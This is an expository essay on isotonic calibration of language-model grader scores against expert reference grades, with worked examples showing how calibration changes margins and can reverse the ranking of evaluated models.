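# Isotonic calibration of language-model grading scores, and whether raw or calibrated scores compare models more reliably

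## Why the scores of a language-model grader are recalibrated

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using one large language model to grade the outputs of others. Evaluators use it for open-ended work that has no answer key, such as legal opinions, diagnoses and summaries. The grading model is the *judge*, and the model it grades is the *evaluated model*. A *jury* is a group of judges whose scores the evaluator averages.

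The evaluator sends the judge a prompt containing the task, the output and an instruction to return a number, called the *raw score*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, asked ten judges to rate each summary with a whole number from 1 (lowest quality) to 5 (highest), using a separate prompt for each aspect of quality, such as completeness. A model's result is the average raw score over all its outputs, and the *margin* between two models is the difference between their averages. A judge can also compare two outputs and name the better one. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe both formats with one statistical model, in which the judge's grades depend on the same underlying quality as a human grader's but deviate from them in systematic ways, for instance with the length of the answer.

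Most evaluators would prefer human graders but cannot afford them. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that expert labelling by oncologists costs up to $500 an hour. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on 3,108 grading rubrics, at about $29.50 each, while a language model wrote rubrics for two cents each. Writing rubrics is a different task from grading answers, but both take the same people's time. For *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected 13,514 answers from language models. Their human reviewers graded 45 solutions, 15 of them written by models.

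The language-model grader gives every output a raw score. A small sample of outputs, the *calibration sample*, also gets a *reference score*, which the evaluator takes as the standard. Reference scores usually come from human experts and sometimes from a stronger model. The evaluator uses this sample to fit a *calibration map*, a function that turns a raw score into an estimate of the reference score, and then applies the map to all the other outputs to get *calibrated scores*. One way to fit the map is isotonic regression, which picks the best-fitting function among those that never decrease.

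Calibration fits a grader's scores to a set of reference grades, so any flaws in those grades carry over to the calibrated scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries graded by both three experts and five crowdworkers. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' grades but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', although the crowdworkers' combined grades were reliable in their own right. A calibration map fitted to the crowdworkers' grades would be nearly flat. Experts can also disagree with each other. When three experts graded the same law solution blind for Nagl and colleagues, their highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 23.9 points on a 100-point scale.

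### Order, level and gap size

A grader can rank outputs correctly and still score them all too low. It can also get the ranking and the average score right while greatly exaggerating the gap between good and bad outputs. The usual measures of agreement are not equally sensitive to errors in ranking, average score and gap size.

The *offset* is the average reference score minus the average judge score on the same outputs, so it is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference between judge and reference scores. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's rank correlation (tau) is the share of output pairs that the judge orders the same way as the reference, minus the share it orders the opposite way, and the common version adjusts for ties. Weighted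 kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and counts a three-point miss more heavily than a one-point miss.

Two invented judges, each grading three outputs, show the difference:

| Measure | Reference 3, 4, 5; judge 2, 3, 4 | Reference 2, 3, 4; judge 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | +1 | 0 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Spearman and Kendall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa (squared weights) | 0.57 | 0.80 |

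The first judge is one point too strict but gets the gaps between scores right, while the second has no offset but doubles every gap. Both rank correlations are perfect in both columns because they depend only on order. A constant offset doesn't change them, but it raises the root mean squared error and, wherever judge and reference agree better than chance, moves weighted kappa towards zero.

The share of error that comes from a constant offset varies from judge to judge. It can be calculated from published figures, because the mean squared error equals the squared offset plus the variance of the individual differences. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared a small judge, GPT-4.1-nano, with a stronger reference model, GPT-5, on 480 responses. The judge averaged 0.840 and the reference 0.754, an offset of −0.086 (reference minus judge), and the root mean squared error was 0.230. Removing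 the offset would reduce this only to about 0.213. The bigger problem was that the judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses, and its Spearman correlation with the reference was a moderate 0.446.

### How far judges miss

Level errors are easy to find in recent models. Nagl and colleagues had six judges grade law solutions that human reviewers had also graded. On the 15 model-written solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.2 points above the reviewers' average and Qwen3.5-397B 16.7 points above, while GPT-5.4-mini came within half a point. On human-written solutions, Gemini scored only 6.8 points above the reviewers' average, so a judge's offset can differ between model-written and human-written work.

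The order of the evaluated models barely changed with the judge. The other five judges' rankings of the twelve systems had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the ranking from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, two alternative judges gave higher scores than the main one by a roughly constant amount but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Both comparisons measure only agreement between judges, which can make the same mistakes.

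The size of the gaps between models varies more from judge to judge than the models' order does. In the law benchmark, Opus 4.7 is the strongest system under the main judge and Llama 4 the weakest. Opus 4.7 leads Llama 4 by 29.7 points when Qwen grades and by 45.0 when Gemini grades, on nearly the same set of answers. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes judges that compress the middle of the scale. The scores from Sood's judge varied less than the reference scores, with a standard deviation of 0.132 compared with 0.227.

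The clearest case of a stretched gap comes from a study of decompiled code. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, usually with meaningless variable names, and a language model can then rewrite the result to make it readable. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026), a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated code before and after such a rewrite from 1 to 5, and one person who did not know the hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs. The judge and the human ranked the code similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77 for overall usefulness, and both preferred the rewritten code in at least 18 of the 20 pairs. But the human's average rose from 3.00 to 4.25, a gap of 1.25, while the judge's rose from 1.30 to 4.75, a gap of 3.45, which is 2.8 times as large.

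Most of the disagreement is on the code before the rewrite, where the offset is +1.70, compared with −0.50 on the rewritten code. The offset over both kinds together is +0.60, but adding 0.60 to every judge score would not change the gap between the two kinds of code.

Asjad does not call this a proven error of the judge. The human was a volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering, and the comparison was not part of the registered plan. When the volunteer rated four pairs a second time, only a quarter of the ratings matched. Nobody had validated either instrument, and the judge and the main rewriting model come from the same developer. The factor of 2.8 therefore deserves little weight, but the judge and the volunteer still disagree about gap size in a consistent direction, in 17 of 20 pairs and on all four qualities rated. A rank correlation alone would not have shown this disagreement.

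Language-model judges can also rank models in the wrong order. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare answers from four AI tools in pairs, and gave the same pairs to three judges. The judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best tool but reported more lopsided wins. On the full ranking, the average Kendall correlation with the physicians was 0.467 for the best judge, −0.067 for a jury, and −0.200 for the worst judge, GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. These figures are coarse, because four tools form only six pairs and reversing one pair changes Kendall's tau by a third, but they still suggest that judges can get the order wrong as well as the level.

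### What an isotonic correction changed

Li and colleagues tested calibration on a jury whose members change from output to output. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, picks the judges it predicts will agree with human graders on a given text and weights their scores by predicted reliability. Before calibrating, they charted each judge's offset from the human average on two datasets, one for the completeness of summaries and one for groundedness, which is whether an answer sticks to its source documents. The weaker judges, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4-reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, tended to have the largest offsets. They then fitted an isotonic map for each judge within each dataset and rebuilt the jury from the calibrated scores.

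| Grader | Quality and data | Kendall's tau, raw | Kendall's tau, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | Groundedness, all datasets | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Jury | Completeness, all datasets | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Groundedness, RagTruth | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Completeness, UniSumEval | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Completeness, all datasets | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Groundedness, RagTruth | 0.32 | undefined |

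The changes for the jury are small and go in opposite directions. Because the calibration map never decreases, it cannot reverse the order of two outputs, but it can give them the same score, as it did for some single judges. On UniSumEval, the map turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s, and agreement with the human ranking fell. On RagTruth, it gave all the outputs graded by Gemini 2.0 Flash the same score, so they could not be ranked. The same happened with four of the other nine judges on that dataset.

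In the fifth row, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a little agreement on each of the three completeness datasets but gained when the datasets were pooled, probably because each dataset had its own calibration map. Separate maps can bring scores from different datasets to a common level, which corrects the order of outputs across datasets even though ties obscure some of the order within each one.

Li and colleagues conclude that calibration sometimes improves alignment with human graders and may in other cases amplify the bias. However, Kendall's tau is an odd measure to use here because it ignores the level of the scores, which calibration is mainly meant to correct. It was also applied to rankings of single outputs, whereas a comparison of models ranks averages over hundreds of outputs.

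### What each use of a score requires

Ranking models is the least demanding use of a judge's scores. The raw margin between models A and B equals the reference margin minus the difference between the judge's offsets on A and on B, so an offset shared by both models cancels out. Unequal offsets change the margin and can reverse the ranking. If the judge is half a point stricter on A than on B, a true lead of 0.3 for A becomes a deficit of 0.2.

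A reported average, such as "the model averages 3.8 out of 5", is accurate only if the grader's scores for that model's outputs are neither too high nor too low on average. Ranking the outputs correctly does not ensure this. Sood argues for using judges mainly to compare models, but concedes that safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations need an absolute scale.

Deciding whether each output passes requires accurate scores near the pass mark. In the law benchmark, where 50 points is a pass, the six judges passed between 58% and 88% of the same answers. Nagl and colleagues then removed each judge's measured offset, which narrowed the range to between 46% and 62%. But the share of answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed fell from 74% to 46%, from well above the main judge's 62% to well below it, so a single constant was evidently too crude a correction for that judge.

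Combining scores from several judges requires a common scale, at least when the judges do not all grade the same outputs with the same weights. If the same judges grade every output and their scores are averaged equally, a judge that is lenient by a constant amount raises every average equally and does not affect comparisons. If the judges change between outputs, an output can score higher just because its judges were lenient. Differences in spread matter even when the judges stay the same, because a judge that uses the whole scale influences the ranking more than one that gives nearly everything a 4.

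People most often want the scores in order to compare models, and this is the use for which calibration is least obviously necessary. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), whose jury was stricter than its expert panels, reported raw and calibrated results side by side. Raw scores keep every distinction the judge made, but also any difference in how strictly it graded the two models. Calibrated scores are on the experts' scale, but the map that produces them is fitted to a small sample and may give the same score to outputs that the judge scored differently. When the two sets give different margins or put different models ahead, we need to know which one the comparison should rely on.

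## Fitting the calibration map

A calibration map for a five-point scale is a table with five entries, so it can be fitted by hand. The table shows the features that later make raw and calibrated scores disagree, mainly ties and a narrower range.

### From the sample to the calibrated scores

The evaluator first draws the calibration sample, preferably at random from the outputs that the judge will grade. In the hospital study by Bassett and colleagues, each expert panel graded one randomly chosen model diagnosis per case. This gave 300 graded diagnoses from 23 models, and 30 diagnoses by ward doctors brought the total to 330. However, the researchers had picked 161 of the 300 cases because the ward doctors and the models disagreed most about them, and a judge may be stricter or more lenient on such cases than on ordinary ones.

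Each quality being graded, such as accuracy or safety, usually needs its own calibration map, and so does each rubric. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets. All 17 performed poorly on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric.

Most of the benefit of calibration seems to come from the first hundred or so reference scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade student essays and found that 30 to 100 human-graded essays are enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, methods that learn from one output at a time did about as well after 200 outputs as after the whole pool. Both results concern the average error on single outputs, and telling two similar models apart is harder.

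The evaluator checks the map on outputs that were not used to fit it. Usually, this means splitting the calibration sample into, say, five folds, fitting the map on four and applying it to the fifth. Repeating this for each fold gives every output a calibrated score from a map fitted without its reference score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fits its maps this way. The evaluator can then compare the error of these held-out scores with the error of the raw scores, and with the error after adding the offset to every raw score. If several models answered the same question, their answers belong in the same fold. Otherwise the map is tested on questions it was fitted on, which makes the check too easy.

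Finally, the evaluator refits the map on the whole sample and applies it to every output. The map is valid only for one judge, one prompt and one model version. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the judge's average score, one of them by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts.

### The least-squares problem

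Write sᵢ for the raw score of output i and yᵢ for its reference score. Isotonic regression chooses the function f that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(sᵢ))², subject to f(1) ≤ f(2) ≤ f(3) ≤ f(4) ≤ f(5).

The sum is easier to handle after grouping the outputs by raw score. Let nₛ be the number of outputs with raw score s, and ȳₛ their mean reference score. Then

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(sᵢ))² = (scatter of the reference scores around their group means) + Σₛ nₛ (ȳₛ − f(s))².

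The scatter does not depend on f, so we can fit f using only the counts and the group means. Without the order constraint, the best choice would be f(s) = ȳₛ. The constraint changes this choice only where a higher raw score has a lower mean reference score than a lower raw score does.

Squared error suits this purpose because evaluators later average the calibrated scores. *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) explains that least squares estimates the mean of the response at each value of the predictor, while minimising absolute error estimates the median. Averaging group medians would not generally give the average reference score.

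Statisticians have studied this problem since 1955, and the standard way to solve it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Start with one block per raw score, and record its count and its mean reference score.
2. Look for two neighbouring blocks in which the higher raw score has the lower mean. Merge them, and give the new block the mean reference score of all its outputs.
3. Repeat until the means never fall from one block to the next.

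General-purpose software can mishandle tied raw scores, which are very common on a five-point scale. De Leeuw and colleagues describe three ways to treat ties. The one they call most common in practice lets outputs with the same raw score receive different fitted values. This doesn't work for calibration, because a new output with a raw score of 3 needs a single calibrated score. Grouping the outputs by raw score before fitting avoids the problem.

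### A worked map

Suppose a judge and a group of experts have both graded the same 100 outputs, with these invented results:

| Raw score | Outputs | Mean reference score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.600 |
| 2 | 25 | 3.2 | 3.200 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.9 | 3.855 |
| 4 | 25 | 3.8 | 3.855 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.600 |

The only violation is between raw scores 3 and 4, where the mean reference score falls from 3.9 to 3.8. The algorithm merges the two groups and gives them the value (30 × 3.9 + 25 × 3.8) / 55 = 3.855. This lies between the neighbouring values, 3.2 and 4.6, so the algorithm stops. The last column gives the finished map.

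One merge can cause another. If the outputs with a raw score of 2 had averaged 3.87, they would have been in order at the start, just below the next group's 3.9. But the merged block's average of 3.855 would then have been below 3.87, so the algorithm would have merged all three groups.

The drop from 3.9 to 3.8 may well be due to chance. If reference scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.85, the difference between the two group means has a standard error of about 0.23, more than twice the drop. The resulting tie doesn't prove that outputs the judge scored 3 and 4 are equally good, and another sample of 100 outputs might give them different calibrated scores.

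### What the fit guarantees

Each block's calibrated score equals the mean reference score of its outputs. In the finished map, the blocks on either side of a block have strictly lower and strictly higher values, so its value could move slightly up or down without breaking the order. If the value were not the mean, moving it towards the mean would reduce the squared error, and the map would not be the best fit.

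The calibrated scores therefore have the same average as the reference scores. The *residual* of an output is its reference score minus its calibrated score. Residuals sum to zero within each block and so over the whole sample. In the example, the judge's average was 3.00 before calibration and (10 × 2.6 + 25 × 3.2 + 55 × 3.855 + 10 × 4.6) / 100 = 3.64 after it, the same as the experts' average. Because the fit always gives an offset of zero on the calibration sample, that offset is no evidence that the map is good.

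van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove something stronger: no further transformation of the calibrated scores can reduce the squared error on the sample. Leaving the raw scores alone is itself a never-decreasing map, so isotonic regression cannot have a larger squared error on the sample than the raw scores do. On new outputs it can. And the residuals average zero only over the sample as a whole, so one evaluated model's outputs can have residuals averaging +0.2 while another's average −0.2.

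The order constraint prevents outputs from swapping places but allows ties, and in the example 55 of the 100 outputs end up with the same calibrated score. The steps are also uneven. Moving from a raw score of 1 to 2 adds 0.6 points to the calibrated score, moving from 3 to 4 adds nothing, and moving from 4 to 5 adds about 0.75. This unevenness can change the order of model averages, even though single outputs cannot swap places.

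Evaluators should not round the calibrated scores. Rounding this map's values to whole numbers gives 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which raises the average from 3.64 to 3.75 and ties the 1s with the 2s.

### Averaged scores and the ends of the scale

A jury's average is often not a whole number, so a five-entry table has no entry for it. Van der Laan and van der Laan interpolate linearly between the nearest scores in the calibration sample. With the map above, an average of 2.5 is halfway between the entries for 2 and 3, so it becomes 3.53. An average of 4.33 becomes 4.10, and anything between 3 and 4 becomes 3.855. Interpolation never reverses the order of two scores, but the guarantee about averages covers only the scores used in the fit.

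The evaluator can avoid interpolation by fitting a separate map for each judge and averaging the calibrated scores. The evaluator can also fit the map directly to the jury's mean scores. Three judges on a five-point scale can produce 13 different means, so 100 outputs would leave an average of fewer than eight for each, and the map would be noisier.

Van der Laan and van der Laan assign any raw score outside the range of the calibration sample the map's value at the nearest end of that range. If no output in the sample had received a 1, the map would start at 2, and every later 1 would be calibrated to 3.2, the same value as a 2.

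The calibrated range is narrow even when the sample covers the whole scale. In the example, no output can score below 2.6 or above 4.6, however bad or good it is. The experts gave the ten outputs that the judge scored 5 an average of 4.6, so 4.6 is the best prediction for a 5, although they rated some of those outputs higher and some lower.

### Other maps

The simplest alternative adds the offset to every score. *Linear calibration* fits a straight line, f(s) = a + bs, by least squares. It also matches the sample mean and, if b is positive, creates no ties. However, it cannot correct a judge that is accurate at one end of the scale and too strict at the other.

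*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, σ(As + B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It was designed for yes-or-no outcomes, so for grades the evaluator first rescales the reference scores to run from 0 to 1. The curve's output stays within that range, and it is strictly increasing when A is positive. *Beta calibration* has one more parameter. It maps a score p between 0 and 1 to σ(a log p + b log(1 − p) + c), which allows different corrections near the two ends. Li (2026) notes in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of p is the special case b = −a. On a rescaled five-point grade, the lowest and highest scores are exactly 0 and 1, where one of the logarithms is infinite, so the evaluator has to move those scores slightly inwards.

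*Quantile matching*, long used in educational testing under the name equipercentile equating, finds the share of the judge's scores at or below s and returns the reference score with the same share of reference scores at or below it. A simpler method applies a linear function that gives the judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the reference scores.

Some methods use more than the raw score. Landesberg and Narayan recommend predicting the reference score from the raw score and features such as the answer's length, then fitting an isotonic map to the ranks of those predictions. Including length made their rankings more accurate, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. The isotonic step still matches the sample mean, but two outputs with the same raw score can get different calibrated scores, and a long answer can fall below a short one that the judge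 scored lower. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, also use the judge's written rationale. Across four datasets, their regressions consistently outperformed the uncalibrated judge on the measures they were fitted to optimise.

### Predicting scores or reproducing their spread

The invented example shows how far these maps can diverge. Suppose the 100 reference scores consist of 3 ones, 10 twos, 27 threes, 40 fours and 20 fives, which fits the group means above. Their average is 3.64 and their standard deviation 1.01. The maps then give:

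| Map | Raw 1 | Raw 2 | Raw 3 | Raw 4 | Raw 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Offset added | 1.64 | 2.64 | 3.64 | 4.64 | 5.64 | 3.64 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Linear, least squares | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.64 | 4.06 | 4.49 | 3.64 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Isotonic | 2.60 | 3.20 | 3.855 | 3.855 | 4.60 | 3.64 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
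| Mean and standard deviation matched | 1.88 | 2.76 | 3.64 | 4.52 | 5.40 | 3.64 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Quantile matching | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.90 | 0.99 | 1.08 |

Isotonic and linear regression predict the experts' scores with the smallest errors, but their predictions have only about half the spread of those scores. The two matching methods reproduce the spread but predict the scores of individual outputs less accurately. This is because regression minimizes prediction error, while matching adjusts the scores to have the same spread as the experts'.

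Regression estimates the average reference score of outputs with a given raw score. When the judge's scores correlate weakly with the reference scores, these estimates stay close to the overall average. For a least-squares line, the standard deviation of the calibrated scores equals the reference standard deviation multiplied by the absolute value of the correlation between judge and reference. Here the correlation is 0.48, so the calibrated scores have a little under half the spread of the reference scores.

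Quantile matching fits a map that makes the distribution of calibrated scores match that of the reference scores. It doesn't use which reference score belongs to which output, so shuffling the reference scores among the outputs would leave the map unchanged. Even if a judge graded at random, its calibrated scores would have roughly the right mean and spread. Isotonic regression would give the same judge a nearly flat map, which correctly shows that its scores are useless.

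Regression is better for comparing model averages, because the average of expected reference scores estimates the average reference score. On a coarse scale, quantile matching can get even the overall average wrong. In the example, it gives 3.90 instead of 3.64 because it has to move each group of tied outputs together.

Spread matters when the evaluator wants to know how many outputs pass. With a pass mark of 4, the experts passed 60% of the outputs, but only 10% of the isotonic scores reach 4, compared with 65% of the quantile-matched ones. The evaluator can still use isotonic regression by fitting it to the experts' passes, coding a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If the experts passed 1, 10, 22, 17 and 10 of the outputs in the five groups, the map gives pass probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.00. Their average over the sample is 0.60, which matches the experts' pass rate.

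### The comparison of 17 methods

Subasic and colleagues tested their methods on more than 62,000 five-point scores by four judges and held out 30% of the data. They measured the average absolute error, the share of exact matches with the human score, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Fourteen of the 17 methods were significantly better than the raw scores. The medians for four of them are below, with raw values calculated from the reported percentage changes.

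| Method | Absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | about 0.77 | about 0.37 | about 42% | – |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% | 1 |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% | 9 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% | 12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% | 16 |

Isotonic regression cut the absolute error by 26% and tied for the highest rate of exact matches, but the distribution of the raw scores was closer to that of the human scores. Subasic and colleagues point out that a method can achieve a low error by pulling every prediction towards the average, as regression does when the judge is mediocre.

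I don't think the overall rank settles which map to use for comparing models. One of the three measures directly assesses how well the distributions match, and absolute error favours medians, whereas isotonic regression estimates means. The comparison also evaluated quantile matching repeatedly as data came in but isotonic regression only once, and the plots of individual methods show each one at its best point. This could make the methods evaluated more often look better, though Subasic and colleagues report that quantile matching also led when it had seen all the data.

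The median Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Calibration changed the level and spread of the scores, but the judges ranked single outputs about as well as before. Subasic and colleagues say that this holds by construction for never-decreasing maps, though strictly it holds only if the map creates no ties. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, warns that isotonic regression can change ranking measures by creating ties, as it did for some judges in the Jury-on-Demand study.

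### A map without ties

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had judges rate recorded conversations between strangers from 0 to 10 for how successful they were. The reference scores came from the participants' own survey answers. The team considered only straight-line maps to limit overfitting. A line with a positive slope is strictly increasing, so it adds no ties and leaves the judge's rank correlation with the reference unchanged.

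They then compared ways of fitting the line, measuring how close each brought the calibrated scores to the human distribution. With 32 randomly chosen conversations, a least-squares line gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.77, worse than the 0.70 for raw scores. Matching the mean and standard deviation reduced the distance to 0.51, and minimising it directly reduced it to 0.48. They recommend matching the mean and standard deviation on a fixed set of 32 carefully chosen conversations.

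The poor result for least squares is unsurprising, because even the best judge had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the reference. Scores fitted by least squares for such a judge have roughly a third of the reference scores' spread. The narrower spread doesn't mean that they predict a conversation's success any worse. Züfle and colleagues wanted different judges to share a scale, and their choice is sensible for that purpose.

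Putting the judges on a shared scale did not make them accurate. On 200 new conversations with AI systems and human agents, matching the mean and standard deviation reduced the average distance between the judges' distributions of overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. But when people had picked which of two conversations completed the task better, most judges agreed with them no more often than a rule that always chose the shorter conversation, which matched people's choices 65% of the time.

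### Overfitting

According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression is more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling and should do at least as well only with more than about 1,000 samples. That advice is for classifiers, whose probabilities are nearly all different, so an isotonic map can have many steps. Even there, smaller samples can be enough. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) calibrated language models' confidence in their answers to mathematics questions. Isotonic regression often reduced calibration error more than Platt scaling did, and 50 examples already helped substantially.

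On a five-point scale, the map has at most five values, and overfitting mostly means that some of them are estimated from very few outputs. In the invented example, the entry for a raw score of 1 is the mean of ten reference scores, with a standard error of about 0.3. The merged entry for 3 and 4 is the mean of 55, with a standard error of about 0.11. The map is least certain at its ends, and the calibrated scores of the strongest and weakest models depend most on those ends.

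Li reports a more extreme failure. The study combined the verdicts of 38 to 174 judges into one probability, then used it to predict which of two responses was better. According to Li, isotonic regression and an unrestricted beta map overfitted because the combined probabilities took only a few distinct values. Both maps had a loss close to zero on all four benchmarks, but they gave every pair the same or nearly the same score, which left no ranking. Li therefore recommends a beta map with a penalty that keeps it close to the raw scores, and Platt scaling as a fallback.

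I doubt that the small number of distinct values explains this. Having fewer values limits how many steps an isotonic map can have, which should make overfitting harder. Isotonic regression would also produce a flat map with almost no loss if nearly all the labels in the sample were the same. The labels were yes-or-no verdicts, so the result is weak evidence about grades from 1 to 5.

A finer grading scale raises the risk that an isotonic map will fit chance differences between small groups of essays with the same score. In the Portuguese part of the essay study by Sunkavalli, the judges marked five skills from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so an essay's total could take 26 different values. A calibration sample of 100 essays would average fewer than four essays per value.

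Isotonic regression is a reasonable choice with 100 or more reference scores on a five-point scale. With 30 scores, or a much finer scale, I would start with the offset or a straight line and use a more flexible map only if its error on the held-out folds is clearly smaller.

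## How calibration changes margins and the order of models

Evaluators rank models by their average scores, and calibration can reverse the order of two averages even though it never reverses the order of two outputs. The averages can switch because the steps of a calibration map differ in size, and one model's average may depend mostly on the large steps while another's depends on the small ones.

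### The margin as a sum of steps

Take a five-point scale and a calibration map f. The calibrated score of an output with raw score s is the map's lowest value plus every step up to s:

f(s) = f(1) + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(s) − f(s−1)].

An output with a raw score of 4 collects the steps to 2, 3 and 4, while an output with a raw score of 1 collects none. Now average over all of model A's outputs. The step to level k counts once for every output that scores k or more, so its weight in the average is the share of such outputs, written A(k). With k running from 2 to 5,

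average calibrated score of A = f(1) + Σₖ [f(k) − f(k−1)] × A(k).

The same formula holds for model B. Subtracting one from the other removes f(1) and leaves the margin:

margin of A over B = Σₖ [f(k) − f(k−1)] × [A(k) − B(k)].

For raw scores every step is 1, so the raw margin is the sum of the four differences in shares. Calibration changes the steps but not the shares. The same formula applies to a jury's average, with more levels and smaller steps.

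The map fitted to 100 outputs in the worked example has the values 2.6, 3.2, 3.855, 3.855 and 4.6. The steps between them are 0.6, 0.655, 0 and 0.745, which add up to 2, compared with 4 on the raw scale, so margins tend to shrink by about half. If every step were 0.5, all margins would halve and the order of models would stay the same. The order can change because the steps are unequal.

### A reversal

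Suppose the judge gives model A a 3 every time, and gives model B a 1 in 45% of cases and a 5 in the other 55%.

| Level k | A's share at k or more | B's share at k or more | Difference | Raw step × difference | Calibrated step × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.270 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.295 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.410 |
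| Margin of A over B | | | | −0.20 | +0.155 |

B leads on raw averages, 3.20 to 3.00, but A leads on calibrated averages, 3.855 to 3.70. On the raw scale, a 5 is as far above a 3 as a 1 is below it. On the calibrated scale, a 5 is only about 0.75 above a 3, while a 1 is about 1.25 below it, so B loses more on its bad answers than it gains on its good ones. B leads on raw scores once more than half of its outputs score 5, but it needs about 63% to lead on calibrated scores. Between those two shares, raw and calibrated scores rank the models in opposite orders.

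If the calibration map holds for both models, the calibrated order is the one the experts would have produced, but that is a big assumption. B's calibrated average also depends entirely on the two ends of the map, each based on only ten outputs.

The result also depends on the choice of calibration map. The least-squares line through the same 100 outputs predicts the experts' scores almost as well as the isotonic map does, but its slope is about 0.42, so it keeps B ahead by 0.08.

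The reversal does not need such extreme models. Here is a more ordinary pair, again with invented scores:

| Model | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | Scores 4 | Scores 5 | Raw average | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 10% | 50% | 35% | 5% | 3.35 | 3.83 |
| E | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45% | 10% | 3.40 | 3.77 |

E has more 4s than D, but under this map a 4 is worth no more than a 3. E also has more 1s and 2s, which still count against it, so its raw lead of 0.05 becomes a deficit of 0.06 after calibration.

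### A margin that disappears

If model A always scores 3 and model C always scores 4, C leads by a full point on raw scores but ties with A on calibrated scores, because this calibration maps 3 and 4 to the same value. It also removes any part of a smaller margin that comes from one model having 4s where the other has 3s. If that is the only difference between two models' score distributions and it affects 20% of cases, a raw lead of 0.20 becomes zero.

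A calibrated margin of zero is weak evidence that A and C are equally good, because the small drop that made isotonic regression merge the 3s and 4s may be due to chance. The sample is compatible with experts preferring the 4s by as much as a third of a point. The raw scores at least show that the judge scored C higher every time.

### When the order is safe

A calibration function that is a straight rising line, f(s) = a + bs with b > 0, multiplies every margin between models by b. It therefore cannot reverse the order of two models or turn a difference between them into a tie. Adding a constant to every score is the case where b = 1, which leaves the margins unchanged.

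The order also cannot reverse under any non-decreasing map if one model's share of outputs at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, because every term in the sum is then zero or positive. This condition is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the general property that increasing functions of the dominating variable have the larger expected value. Ties remain possible, as with C and A, because an isotonic map may be flat wherever the shares differ. Dominance also keeps the calibrated margin between the raw margin times the smallest step and the raw margin times the largest, or between 0 and 0.745 times the raw margin for this map.

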